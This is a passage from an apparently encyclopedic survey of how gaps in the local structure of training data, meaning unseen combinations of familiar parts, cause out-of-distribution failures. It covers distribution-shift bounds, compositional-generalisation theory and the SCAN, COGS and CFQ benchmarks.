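# Out-of-distribution failures caused by gaps in the local structure of training data

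## What a gap in local structure is

In machine learning, a training algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs agree with the correct answers on a training set. People then use the model on inputs outside that set, and how well it does on them is called generalisation. One common failure of generalisation occurs on inputs whose parts all appeared in training, some of them thousands of times, but never next to each other.

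*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) gives a clear example, in which models had to translate simple English sentences into logical formulas. Some nouns, such as "hedgehog", appeared in the training sentences only as the subject of a verb ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test sentences used them as the object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). The models scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences, but only 16–35% on sentences with this and twenty other kinds of "systematic gap". These were small models trained only on about 24,000 examples, so we can't infer much from the scores about how often a current system would fail. They do show that a model can score well on familiar material and much worse on new arrangements of it.

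### Distributions and support

Researchers usually describe such cases using two probability distributions. The training distribution gives each possible input, paired with its correct output, a probability of appearing in the training data, and the test distribution does the same for the data the model has to perform on. For decades, language researchers randomly divided a single pool of data into training and test sets, so the two distributions were the same (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*). Any division into training and test sets, random or not, is called a split. A high score on a random split shows that the model can handle more data of the kind it was trained on.

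*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines test data as out-of-distribution when their distribution differs from that of the training data. This definition is broad, since a change in proportions is enough to satisfy it. A camera system trained on nine daytime pictures for every night-time one, and then used mostly at night, is working out-of-distribution even though its training included night pictures. If all the training pictures had been taken in daytime, the night pictures would also lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs to which that distribution gives non-zero probability. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, observe that theorists have studied changed proportions extensively, whereas new combinations require a model to work on a different support, which is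 harder.

### One missing pair

For example, a program might control the doors and windows of a house. It receives two-word commands and must return one code for the action and one for the object. With three verbs (open, close, lock) and two objects (door, window), there are six possible commands. The training set contains every command except "lock window", in equal numbers. At test time, all six appear equally often.

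| What one counts | Probability in training | Probability at test time |
|---|---|---|
| "lock" as the verb | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| "window" as the object | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| the pair "lock window" | 0 | 1/6 |

Both words in "lock window" are in the support of the training distribution, but the pair is not. The density ratio (how many times more probable something is at test time than in training) is at most 5/3 for any single word and has no finite value for the missing pair.

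A model could learn at least two rules from this training. One translates each word separately. The other does the same, except that after "lock" it always returns the code for the door. Both rules are right on every training example, and would be right on a million more examples of the same five commands, so training accuracy cannot show which one the model learned. They differ only on "lock window", where the second rule locks the door. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that accuracy on the training distribution does not determine how a learned function extends to new combinations of familiar factors.

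A local structure is a small connected piece of an input or output, such as "lock window". A gap is a local structure that occurs at test time but was absent from the training data or very rare in it. What counts as connected depends on the kind of data. *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (Bogin, Gupta and Berant, 2022) represents a computer program as a tree that joins each function to its arguments, and defines local structures as pieces of two to four joined symbols. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) deals with networks of nodes and links, where a local structure is a node together with its neighbours out to a fixed number of steps. To get "lock window" right, a model needs compositional generalisation, which is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that were each seen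 in training.

### The unit of counting

Counting pairs is only one way to decide whether an input is new. Hardly any English input contains a letter that is missing from the training data, but almost every long sentence is new as a whole. Small connected pieces lie between these extremes. They are a useful unit only if their absence from the training data predicts errors, which experiments have to determine.

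Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, built tests that resemble the training data in their parts but not in how those parts are combined. They call the primitive elements of an example its atoms and the combinations its compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then face "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which has the old atoms in a new compound. They split a collection of 239,357 questions so that the atoms were as similar as possible and the compounds as different as possible. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the training and test parts differed by 0.02 in their atoms and by about 0.7 in their compounds. A random split of the same questions gave 0 on both measures. Whether such a test set resembles the training set therefore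 depends on whether one compares atoms or compounds.

Authors who count different units also give opposite labels to the same kind of test. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) train models on chains of functions such as "sort" and "filter", and call unseen chains of known functions out-of-distribution. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) train models on two lookups in a row, and call an unseen combination of two seen lookups "in-domain". A reader who compares accuracy under these two labels without checking which unit each paper uses will compare the wrong figures.

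The same ambiguity arises outside language-like data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) distinguishes between test sets that differ statistically from the training set and test sets that lie outside the region the training data occupy in the model's internal representation. In one supposedly out-of-distribution test, 92% of the materials lay inside that region, so good scores on that test reflected interpolation between known cases.

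### Absent structures and rare ones

A training set is a finite sample, so it can lack a structure that is in the support of the distribution it was drawn from. Suppose residents say "lock window" only once in ten thousand commands. About nine in ten training sets of a thousand commands will then lack the pair. A much larger set will contain it, but a model that always gets it wrong loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of training accuracy, so training may do little to correct the error. If a break-in down the street makes "lock window" a tenth of all commands, the same error lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

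For this reason, the definition of a gap includes very rare structures as well as absent ones, although this makes its boundary less clear. Chang and colleagues note that rare combinations are technically in-distribution but supply so little evidence that in practice they can be grouped with unseen ones. The distinction still matters for remedies, because a rare example can be copied or given more weight during training, while an absent one must first be obtained.

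Uncommon words tend to form uncommon pairs, so rare pairs must also be distinguished from rare words. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, do this with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of a pair's actual frequency divided by the frequency it would have if the two words occurred independently. If "lock" appears in 20% of commands and "window" in 40%, the pair's expected frequency under independence is 8%. If the pair actually appears in only 0.1% of commands, it is eighty times rarer than expected, even though both words are common.

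The same study gives an idea of how common gaps are. From a collection of 400 million captioned images, Qu and Xie kept 21,718 reasonably frequent words, which form about 236 million possible pairs and 1.7 trillion possible triples. Captions of ordinary length can contain only a small fraction of those triples. Gaps are harder to identify in large language models because, as Pruthi and colleagues stress, outsiders mostly do not know what the training set contains. A correct answer to a seemingly new combination may therefore reflect generalisation, or the combination may have been in the data.

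### Failures with other causes

A model can also fail because one of the parts is new. If the house gets a skylight and the word "skylight" was never in the training data, "lock skylight" poses a different problem from "lock window", because the model has no earlier use of the word from which to work out what it refers to. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme form, in which a network represents each item by parameters fitted to that item and so has none to apply to an item that was not in its training data. Wiedemer and colleagues' definition of compositional generalisation excludes such cases. It requires each component, on its own, to have the same support in training and at test time, which is true of the six commands but not of "lock skylight".

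Alternatively, the rule that links inputs to correct outputs may have changed. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Skill at recombining familiar parts doesn't help here, because the input is already familiar and only the correct output is new. They call this kind of change label shift, also known as concept shift. The term's meaning varies between papers: *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "label shift" only for a change in how often each label occurs. A gap by itself is a case of covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes while the correct output for each input stays the same.

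Misleading correlations are harder to distinguish from gaps. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent (a model that can use software tools) trained on factual questions and mathematics problems. The factual questions came with a pair of empty answer tags and usually called for a web search, while the mathematics problems called for running code. When the experimenters added the tags to a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on a part of the input that helps prediction only during training, and the agent's reliance on the tags fits that definition. One could also call this a gap, because the agent had not seen the tags combined with mathematics in training. But the tags had no bearing on which tool was right, whereas both words in "lock window" matter to the answer.

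A gap often leads a model to learn a shortcut. Since "lock" occurs only with "door" in the training commands, the object word adds no information after "lock", and a model can ignore it without penalty. Nam and colleagues found this in world models, which predict how an environment will change under a given action. Their training data came from an expert pushing a block to a target, so whenever the agent was far from the block, the recorded action moved it closer. In those positions, the resulting model responded only weakly to the action it was given. It failed on a task that required steering around the block, even though the positions and the movements each appeared in the training data.

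### The models

Most of the evidence on gaps comes from a few types of model. One is the sequence-to-sequence model, which turns one string of symbols into another, such as a question into a database query. Its encoder converts the input into vectors (lists of numbers), and its decoder produces the output one symbol at a time, based on the input and the symbols already produced. Bogin and colleagues point out that such a model handles a program as a flat string, so two symbols joined in the program's tree may be far apart in that string.

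A transformer is a network built around attention. For each position in a string, attention computes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. Transformers can serve as both the encoder and the decoder of a sequence-to-sequence model. Many language models use only a decoder, which predicts each symbol from the ones before it.

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. In each layer, every node combines its own vector with the sum of its neighbours' vectors, so after three layers a node's vector can depend only on nodes up to three links away. Two nodes with the same local structure, as Yehudai and colleagues define it, therefore always receive the same output.

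### Structural and incidental failure

When a model gets "lock window" wrong, one may blame the model or the data. A structural failure follows from the model's architecture, representation or learning rule, so that more data of the same kind would not remove it. An incidental failure follows from which examples were collected, so that it disappears once the missing ones are added. (Kim and Linzen use "structural generalization" for something else, the handling of new combinations of familiar sentence structures.)

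Fixing one error does not show whether the fault lies in the training set or in how the model learns. Adding "lock window" to the training set will probably fix that command in either case. A more informative test is to introduce the skylight with new data that contain only "open skylight". If the model then needs separate examples of "close skylight" and "lock skylight", every new object will bring its own gaps, and the fault lies in how the model learns. If it handles both commands without further examples, the original training set had too little variety.

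Researchers disagree about which of these is typical. Rocha and colleagues hold that scale and data do not fix the failures, while Pruthi and colleagues trace much of the variation in published results to how experimenters chose their training and test sets. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) raises the possibility that networks build their internal representations out of reusable parts, but only for combinations in their training data. This would make it harder to tell the two apart. Inspecting such a network on "lock door" would reveal separate components for the verb and the object, yet the network could still fail on "lock window".

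## What distribution-shift theory guarantees about unseen patterns

The simplest guarantee for covariate shift, the kind of shift that a gap produces, depends on one number, κ (kappa). If no event is more than κ times as likely at test time as in training, then a model's expected test error is at most κ times its expected training error. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, treat this as folklore and supply a proof. For plain error rates the proof takes one line. The inputs that a model gets wrong are themselves an event, so they can be at most κ times as likely at test time as in training. (Training error here means the error rate over the whole training distribution, including examples that the training set happened to miss.)

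Suppose a pattern makes up 0.1% of training inputs and 10% of test inputs, while everything else becomes slightly less common. Then κ is 100. A model that fails on this pattern and nowhere else has a training error of 0.1% and a test error of 10%, the most the guarantee allows. To guarantee a test error below 1%, the training error would have to be below 0.01%. If the pattern makes up 0.001% of training inputs, κ is 10,000. If it never occurs in training, no finite κ exists and there is no bound.

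Importance weighting, the usual remedy for covariate shift, also fails on patterns absent from the training data, because there are no examples to reweight. It weights each training example by the ratio of its test density to its training density, so an example of a rare pattern that is a hundred times as common at test time would count a hundred times. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen et al., 2025) points out that such methods assume the test support lies inside the training support.

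### Bounds based on divergence

Other guarantees add a penalty to the training error instead of multiplying it. Ben-David and colleagues gave the best-known one in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), for models that sort inputs into two classes. In outline:

test error ≤ training error + D + λ

Here λ (lambda) is the lowest combined error, training plus test, of any single rule in the model's class. D is the largest difference, for any two rules in that class, between how often they disagree in training and how often they disagree at test time. It equals half the HΔH-divergence.

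*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the derivation. Let h* be the rule with the lowest combined error. The model's test error is at most the test error of h* plus the rate at which the model and h* disagree at test time. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in training by at most D. They can disagree in training only where at least one is wrong, so their training disagreement rate is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

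The same steps work for the house with six commands, one of which is missing from training. The rule that translates each word separately and the rule that always locks the door agree on every training input but disagree on a sixth of test inputs. No other pair of rules has a larger gap between training and test disagreement, so D is 1/6. Since the word-by-word rule is right everywhere, λ is zero. A model with perfect training accuracy therefore has a test error of at most 1/6, and a model that answers "lock window" by locking the door has exactly that error. The bound is finite even though κ is not, but only because it allows for the model getting the missing command wrong every time.

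Many tests of compositional generalisation contain only new combinations. If the class of rules is rich enough, D is 1 on these tests, and the bound allows any test error up to 100%. Tian (2024) gives a version in *Lecture 2* that uses twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. When the training and test distributions don't overlap, that term alone is 200%.

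The two kinds of bound also differ for patterns that are rare but present in the training data. In the example with κ = 100, D is at most 9.9%, so when λ is zero, both bounds allow a test error of 10%. If better training lowers the training error from 0.1% to 0.001%, the density-ratio bound falls to 0.1%, but the divergence bound stays at about 9.9%.

Researchers can estimate D without knowing any correct test outputs, for instance by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, but they need correct test outputs to estimate λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ the non-estimable term and describes it as a measure of how hard the problem was to begin with.

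This matters because a common remedy reduces D without checking λ. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) describes the remedy as looking for a representation in which training and test inputs resemble each other and training performance does not suffer. Suppose such a representation drops the object word after "lock". "Lock window" then becomes identical to the familiar "lock door", D falls from 1/6 to 2/15, and training accuracy stays perfect. But no rule that relies on this representation can get both commands right, so λ rises from zero to 1/6. The model still gets "lock window" wrong, and the quantities one can measure, D and training accuracy, do not reveal the failure.

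Later bounds include explicit terms for inputs that the training data covers poorly. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) counts the inputs whose training density is below a threshold and whose test density is at or above it, and accounts separately for representations that merge distinct inputs. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) splits the test error into two parts. The first covers the region where the distributions overlap, and a divergence multiplies the training error there, much as κ does. The second covers the region where training is uninformative, and adds the worst test error that any available rule could have. For the six commands, that worst case is again 1/6.

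No bound can remove this 1/6 without further assumptions. As *From Approximation to Emergence* argues, two test problems can agree on all training data and disagree on the unseen region, and then no learner can guarantee a low error on both. For example, "lock window" might lock the window in one house but lock the door in another, where the windows have no locks and the installer has reassigned the command. The five training commands produce identical data in both houses, so whatever a model trained on them predicts for "lock window" will be wrong in at least one house. One recent response, called testable learning, also gives the learner unlabelled test inputs and requires it to either return an accurate model or reject the test data.

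### Labelling rules outside the support

The two houses differ in their labelling rule, the function from inputs to correct outputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that there is no definite answer to whether this rule changed between training and test for inputs outside the training support.

One bound replaces λ with an explicit measure of change in the labelling rule. This measure is the smaller of two averages of the difference between the training rule and the test rule, one over training inputs and the other over test inputs. However, a probability distribution determines the correct outputs only for inputs that it can produce. The training distribution cannot produce "lock window", so the training rule's output for it can be defined arbitrarily without changing any training probability. Depending on that choice, the average over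 test inputs can be 0 or 1/6.

In this example, the average over training inputs is still meaningful because every training command also occurs at test time. If the test contains only new combinations, neither average has a definite value. The bound is then loose, and sampling cannot estimate it.

People know what "lock window" means from English, not from the training distribution. Calling a gap a covariate shift assumes that the same rule applies beyond the training data. That assumption is usually reasonable, but the training data cannot confirm it.

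Chen and Xia compare each test input with nearby training inputs. They use optimal transport to pair up the two distributions so that the total distance between partners is small, then measure the change in the labelling rule as the average difference in output between partners. This measure is well defined even when the training and test inputs don't overlap, and they prove that it can be estimated from samples. Their bound assumes that the model and the loss function are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the input can change the result only by a proportionate amount. The approach suits smooth problems better than commands. The nearest partners of "lock window" are "lock door", "open window" and "close window", none of which has the right pair of codes, so the measure registers a change of rule even in the house where every word keeps its meaning.

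### The objection that the bounds are too pessimistic

A divergence bound can be far too high even for a model that is certain to succeed. Suppose a model can learn only rules that translate each word separately. It learns "lock" from "lock door" and "window" from "open window", so perfect training accuracy guarantees perfect test accuracy. Yet D is still 1/6, because two rules that agree only on how to translate "lock" and "window" disagree on all five training commands but on only five of the six test commands. The bound therefore allows a 17% test error when the true error is zero.

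Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) make this objection in general terms in *Beyond Discrepancy*. They observe that many large models do well on test data that differ considerably from their training data, though the theory rarely guarantees high accuracy on such data. They instead assume that some feature map, a way of describing the inputs, brings training and test data together and preserves what matters for the answer. The remaining problem is to find this map.

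In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the inputs are points in a plane, and either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate is enough to classify them. If the horizontal coordinate alone classifies the training points badly, a learner can discard it and use the vertical one, even in regions with no training points. If both coordinates work in training, the learner may be able to choose between them using unlabelled test points, which may lie close to training points in only one coordinate. Otherwise, it needs a few labelled test points. The researchers prove that training data alone are enough only if every feature map that classifies the training data optimally also relates them correctly to the test data.

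Kong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming that what changes is irrelevant to the answer. If the change affects only a few pixels, such as those in a photograph's background, a model can in principle recognise a cow on the moon. If it affects every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the model can recognise the object only when the change is moderate, and it may mistake a cat photographed from behind for another animal.

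These results justify optimism about some gaps. A missing combination of cow and moon need not matter, because the cow alone determines the label. But both words in "lock window" determine the output, so Kong and colleagues' assumption does not apply to it. An assumption about how the two words combine would help there.

### A table with one missing cell

Suppose the house's motors take 2 seconds to open the door, 4 to open the window and 3 to lock the door. How long will it take to lock the window?

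| | door | window |
|---|---|---|
| open | 2 | 4 |
| lock | 3 | ? |

If windows take twice as long as doors, the answer is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 seconds. If windows take two seconds longer than doors, it is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 seconds. Both rules fit the three known cells perfectly, and more measurements of those cells would not favour either, so the choice between 5 and 6 has to be based on something outside the data.

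A table in which every entry is a row number times a column number has rank one, and a table whose entries are sums of p such products has rank at most p. Netanyahu and colleagues show that if a table and its known top-left block both have rank p, the three known blocks determine the bottom-right block. The missing block equals the bottom-left block times the inverse of the top-left block (or its pseudoinverse, if it has no inverse) times the top-right block. In a rank-one table with 2 at top left, 3 at bottom left and 4 at top right, for example, the missing entry is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6.

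A looser assumption requires more data. Additive tables have rank two, since a row number plus a column number equals (row number × 1) + (1 × column number). Assuming only that the rank is at most two therefore allows both 5 and 6 again. To determine a missing cell under this assumption, we need a three-by-three table with the other eight entries known, and the top-left four must not be degenerate.

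This reasoning leads to their combinatorial density ratio. The ordinary density ratio is infinite for a missing cell. The combinatorial version divides each of the two factors into two groups, which gives four blocks. Training must cover three of the blocks to within a factor κ, and the test distribution may spread over all four. Under the rank assumption, and provided the training error is small enough to begin with, the expected squared error at test time is at most the training error times

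κ² (1 + 64 M⁴/σ⁴)

where M limits the size of the correct outputs and σ measures how far the known corner is from being degenerate. A finite bound now holds for inputs with zero probability in training.

The factor is finite but large. For the motor times, with training spread equally over the three known cells, κ is 3, M is 6 and σ is 2, so the factor is about 47,000. The real sensitivity is much lower. A model that predicts 3.1 instead of 3 in the bottom-left cell would predict 6.2 instead of 6 in the missing one. The theorem is useful mainly for showing which conditions make a guarantee possible.

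Netanyahu and colleagues also use the idea to extrapolate beyond the range of the training data. They describe a new input as a familiar input plus a familiar difference, so that only the combination is new, and fit a model with the required low-rank form. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes an object to goals outside the training range, their method had an average error of 0.022, compared with 0.355 for an ordinary neural network. The method's success depends on how the inputs are described. They constructed a function of two variables that looks like a simple problem of new combinations but has no low-rank structure in its original coordinates. The low-rank model failed on this function until they rewrote the inputs as differences.

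### Knowing how the parts combine

Describing images takes richer rules than sums and products. In Wiedemer and colleagues' model, component functions produce each part of an input separately, and a composition function combines the parts. Their example is a picture of two simple shapes, called sprites. A component function draws each sprite from its position, shape, size and colour, and the composition function lays one drawing over the other.

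In one experiment, a network learned to draw pictures of two overlaid sprites from the sprites' properties. In every training picture, one sprite had a fixed standard form while the other varied freely. The network fitted these pictures almost perfectly but failed when both sprites varied at once, even though it had seen each of them before. A model with a separate drawing network for each sprite and the overlay built in did generalise.

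Their theorem explains the difference. It requires matching support for each component, which they call compositional support. The training data must also contain enough information to learn how each component behaves, which they call sufficient support. If the sprites always appear in nearly the same place, the front one always hides much of the back one, and adding more such pictures won't reveal the hidden part. Every pixel of the back sprite has to be visible in at least one picture.

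When the output is the sum of two functions, one for each component, the proof changes one component slightly and holds the other fixed. The change in the output then depends only on the function of the component that changed. Repeating this for every value of that component recovers its whole function up to a constant, which one known starting point determines. A model that matches the training data must therefore have the right component functions, and will combine them correctly in new cases.

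The theorem assumes that the model already has the correct composition function. For the motor times, this means the model doesn't have to learn whether to add or multiply.

*Learning by Analogy* (2025) allows for several levels of composition and states its condition locally. A new combination is safe if, for each intermediate part, some combination in the training data already covers the inputs to that part. Different parts may rely on different training examples, so the whole combination can be new as long as each small step of the process that generated the data is familiar.

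### How much variety a model needs

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, limit the architecture rather than assume that the learner knows how the parts combine, and they work out how varied the training data must be. Their simplest case is the deep set, a network that computes a vector for each symbol, adds the vectors up and applies an output function to the total. If the output function is simple enough and the true rule has the same form, it is enough for every symbol value to occur at every position in training, even if some combinations of symbols are missing.

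For example, suppose a model is trained to multiply pairs of numbers that form a diamond in the middle of the unit square. Every number from 0 to 1 occurs in some pair, but 0.9 never occurs with 0.9. A deep set can represent multiplication by adding logarithms and then taking the exponential, so it can be right on the whole square.

For a transformer the requirement is stricter. Attention computes a term from two symbols at a time, so one has to establish what the model does with every two symbols. The theorem covers a simplified transformer with one layer, and without the softmax function that standard attention uses to turn scores into weights. It requires that every pair of symbol values occurs in training. Larger combinations may be new. The size of the local structures that training must cover thus depends on the architecture: a missing pair can be harmless for a deep set, while for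 the transformer it removes the guarantee. (Ahuja and Mansouri prove that these models also handle longer inputs than those in training.)

The limits on the architecture are essential. A sufficiently flexible model could equal the correct function on all training inputs and the correct function plus a nonzero constant everywhere else. It would have no training error but be wrong on every new combination. Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge that this shows only that bad solutions exist, not that ordinary training finds them. They leave that question to future theoretical work, though they report experiments in which high-capacity models do fail.

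*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalization. The model's steps must match the true steps of the task. Each intermediate value in the model must also correspond to exactly one true intermediate value, and vice versa, so that the model doesn't treat different cases as the same or identical cases as different. Li verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

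For example, a task might take three binary digits as input. The first step compares the first two digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second step compares that result with the third digit in the same way. Training contains six of the eight possible inputs and omits 100 and 110, so a 1 in first place never occurs with a 0 in third place. This gap does not affect a model with the right structure, because no step takes the first and third digits as its two inputs, and training covers all four possible inputs to each step.

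An ordinary network that received all three digits at once reached 100% accuracy in training and 0% on the two missing inputs, averaged over 25 runs. A network with the right two steps, trained with a penalty against unnecessary distinctions, reached 100% on both. It fell to 0% on the missing inputs without the penalty, and also when Li removed the training examples 001 and 011. In the four remaining examples, the correct answer always equals the second digit, and a network that copies this digit gets both test inputs wrong.

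Li's short proof that the condition is necessary assumes that predictions are correct and that a model can provably generalise only if training has shown every input its internal steps will receive at test time, or if some equivalent constraint holds. Li notes that a model that violates the condition may still generalise, but without a guarantee. The condition also requires knowing the true structure of the task in advance, which is feasible for three binary digits but much harder for English.

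*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) examines what is necessary for compositional generalization in image models. It considers a family of permitted training sets instead of a single one, since many combinations are impossible to collect. Its requirement of linear, orthogonal representations concerns the model's internal geometry, whereas Li's requirement concerns the order of the model's computations.

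### Kernel models can only add

All of these theorems fix the form of the rule in advance. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) derives that form from the learning method. It covers kernel models, which turn each input into a fixed vector and train only the weights of a final sum. The prediction for a new input depends on how similar that input is to each training example. The paper assumes that similarity depends only on the number of shared components, so that a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel models under some conditions.

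They prove that such a model can only add up values, one for each component and each combination of components that occurred in training. With two components, the prediction for a training pair is

f₁(first) + f₂(second) + f₁₂(both)

The last term lets the model fit any training data. A pair that never occurred in training has no such term, so the model's prediction for it is f₁ + f₂. The model can therefore reproduce the cells of a multiplication table that it saw in training, but it cannot extend the multiplication to the missing cells.

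This rules out some basic kinds of reasoning. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to say whether two items belong together. From "A goes with B" and "B goes with C" it should infer that A goes with C. Suppose also that four pairs are missing from training: A–C and D–F, which belong together, and A–F and D–C, which do not. An additive model's scores for A–C and D–F have the same total as its scores for A–F and D–C, because both totals add the same four values. The first total should be high and the second low, so no additive model can get all four pairs right. An additive model can rank items, however, because inferring "A is larger than C" from "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C" requires only a score for each item and the difference between two scores.

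When an input has three components, pairs of components seen in training can also contribute to the prediction. Lippl and Stachenfeld use a task in which a context decides which of two features determines the category. A kernel model can solve this task for new pairs of features if each feature occurred with each context in training. The model cannot solve it when the test pairs a context with a feature it never occurred with in training.

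Even on tasks it can solve, a kernel model may learn the wrong sum of terms. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained one to add two numbers from −4 to 4, using only the 17 pairs that contain a zero. The model fitted these pairs partly through the term f₁₂, which is missing for new pairs, so its answers for those were the correct sums multiplied by a constant below 1. For one representation this factor is 2/3, so the model gives 4 when the correct sum is 6. More training data reduces this error, which they call a memorisation leak. When training covers every pair that contains any of four numbers, instead of just zero, the factor rises to about 0.89.

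The other error they describe is relying on a shortcut. In the hardest version of the context task, the context alone predicts the category for two thirds of the training examples. Models that relied on the context alone got every test case wrong. Whether a model took this shortcut depended on details such as the number of layers, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about the benefits of representing components separately.

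Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained three kinds of deep network on the same tasks, using images instead of symbols. Sums of values predicted the networks' responses well. The networks' answers for new pairs of numbers were too small, and larger training sets mostly reduced the error. On the context task, the networks did better than chance in the easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest. The match with the theory is qualitative, since the theory provides no numerical bounds for deep networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models. They expect that other ways of learning could escape the restriction to sums, and they give a first example.

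## Semantic parsing: programs with unseen pairs of symbols

Semantic parsing is the task of translating a sentence into a program or a logical formula. For example, a parser might translate a question about a film into a database query that retrieves the answer. The house controlled by two-word commands contains a very small semantic parser, which turns "lock window" into something like the program lock(window).

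Semantic parsing is convenient for studying gaps because programs show explicitly which symbols are connected. Anyone with the training set can list every pair of symbols that its programs connect, then look for test programs with a pair not on the list. Researchers arrived at this method gradually. Their first tests held out whole classes of sentences and measured how far accuracy fell.

### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

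The scores on these three tests are outdated. They come from small models that learned each task without first training on general text.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a dataset of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the usual sequence-to-sequence models. When they held out a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right.

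In another split, "jump" appeared in training only as a one-word command, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every combination. The best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. When Lake and Baroni held out "turn left" in the same way, the best network scored 90.3%. They attribute the difference to whether each action appears next to other actions in the training outputs. JUMP never does, but LTURN does in many outputs because commands like "walk left" become LTURN WALK, even though the phrase "turn left" always stands alone.

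They also tried adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with 8 added commands and 88.4% with 32. Each added example therefore helped the model get many other commands right. But a person who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" can understand "jump twice" without any examples of it.

Another split held out all commands that require more than 22 actions, and the best score was 20.8%. The low score reflects both greater length and unseen structure, because long commands also contain new combinations. For example, one test command joins an "around … twice" phrase to an "opposite … thrice" phrase, which no training command does. The networks also failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best one to produce the right number of actions, it scored 60.2%.

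COGS, the source of the hedgehog example, has 21 kinds of held-out combination, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a position where it never appeared in training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares these to filling in a fixed template, because the structure of the sentence is already familiar. The other three are structural. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). In the other two, phrases nest up to two levels deep in training and three to twelve levels deep in the test.

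Kim and Linzen found the structural cases harder than the lexical ones. They also found that accuracy on the held-out combinations varied between runs of the same architecture on the same data, with a standard deviation of six to eight percentage points. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples. One would expect this variation if the training data do not determine the rule for new combinations and the rule a model learns depends on the seed.

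For CFQ, their collection of 239,357 questions, Keysers and colleagues wanted a split that did not depend on anyone's choice of what to hold out. Their measure of how far the combinations differ is called compound divergence:

compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

Here p is a combination's share of all combinations in the training set, q is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all combinations. (The full version gives less weight to combinations that nearly always occur inside the same larger one.) Because the exponent on p is small, whether a combination appears in training matters much more than how often it appears. A combination that makes up 10% of the test set adds 0.1 to the sum if it also makes up 10% of the training set, 0.079 if it makes up 1%, and nothing if it is absent.

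An algorithm then assigns examples to the training and test sets one by one to make this number as large as possible while keeping the individual parts balanced. Keysers and colleagues call the result a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split.

Three models scored 97–99% on random splits of CFQ and 15–19% on MCD splits, with about 96,000 training examples in both cases. On MCD splits of SCAN, they scored 1–6%. Across splits with many levels of divergence, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for 11–22%. The most common error was leaving out part of the question, such as one of two verbs joined by "and".

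Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, tested whether more data would solve the problem by generating training sets of about 10,000 to nearly 900,000 questions. Even with the largest set, a moderate compound divergence of 0.2 gave about ten times as many errors as a random split. The error rate on random splits levelled off after 100,000 to 300,000 examples, whereas at higher divergences it was still falling at the end of the range. More data of the same kind therefore helped most, though slowly, when the test required new combinations. They kept the model's size and the number of training steps fixed, so they did not test how well a larger model would have done.

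They also expanded the grammar that generates the questions. Adding about fifteen rules for building sentences raised the error rate on random splits more than adding nearly two hundred rules that mostly introduced vocabulary, even though the new vocabulary allowed many more possible questions.

### From whole test sets to single programs

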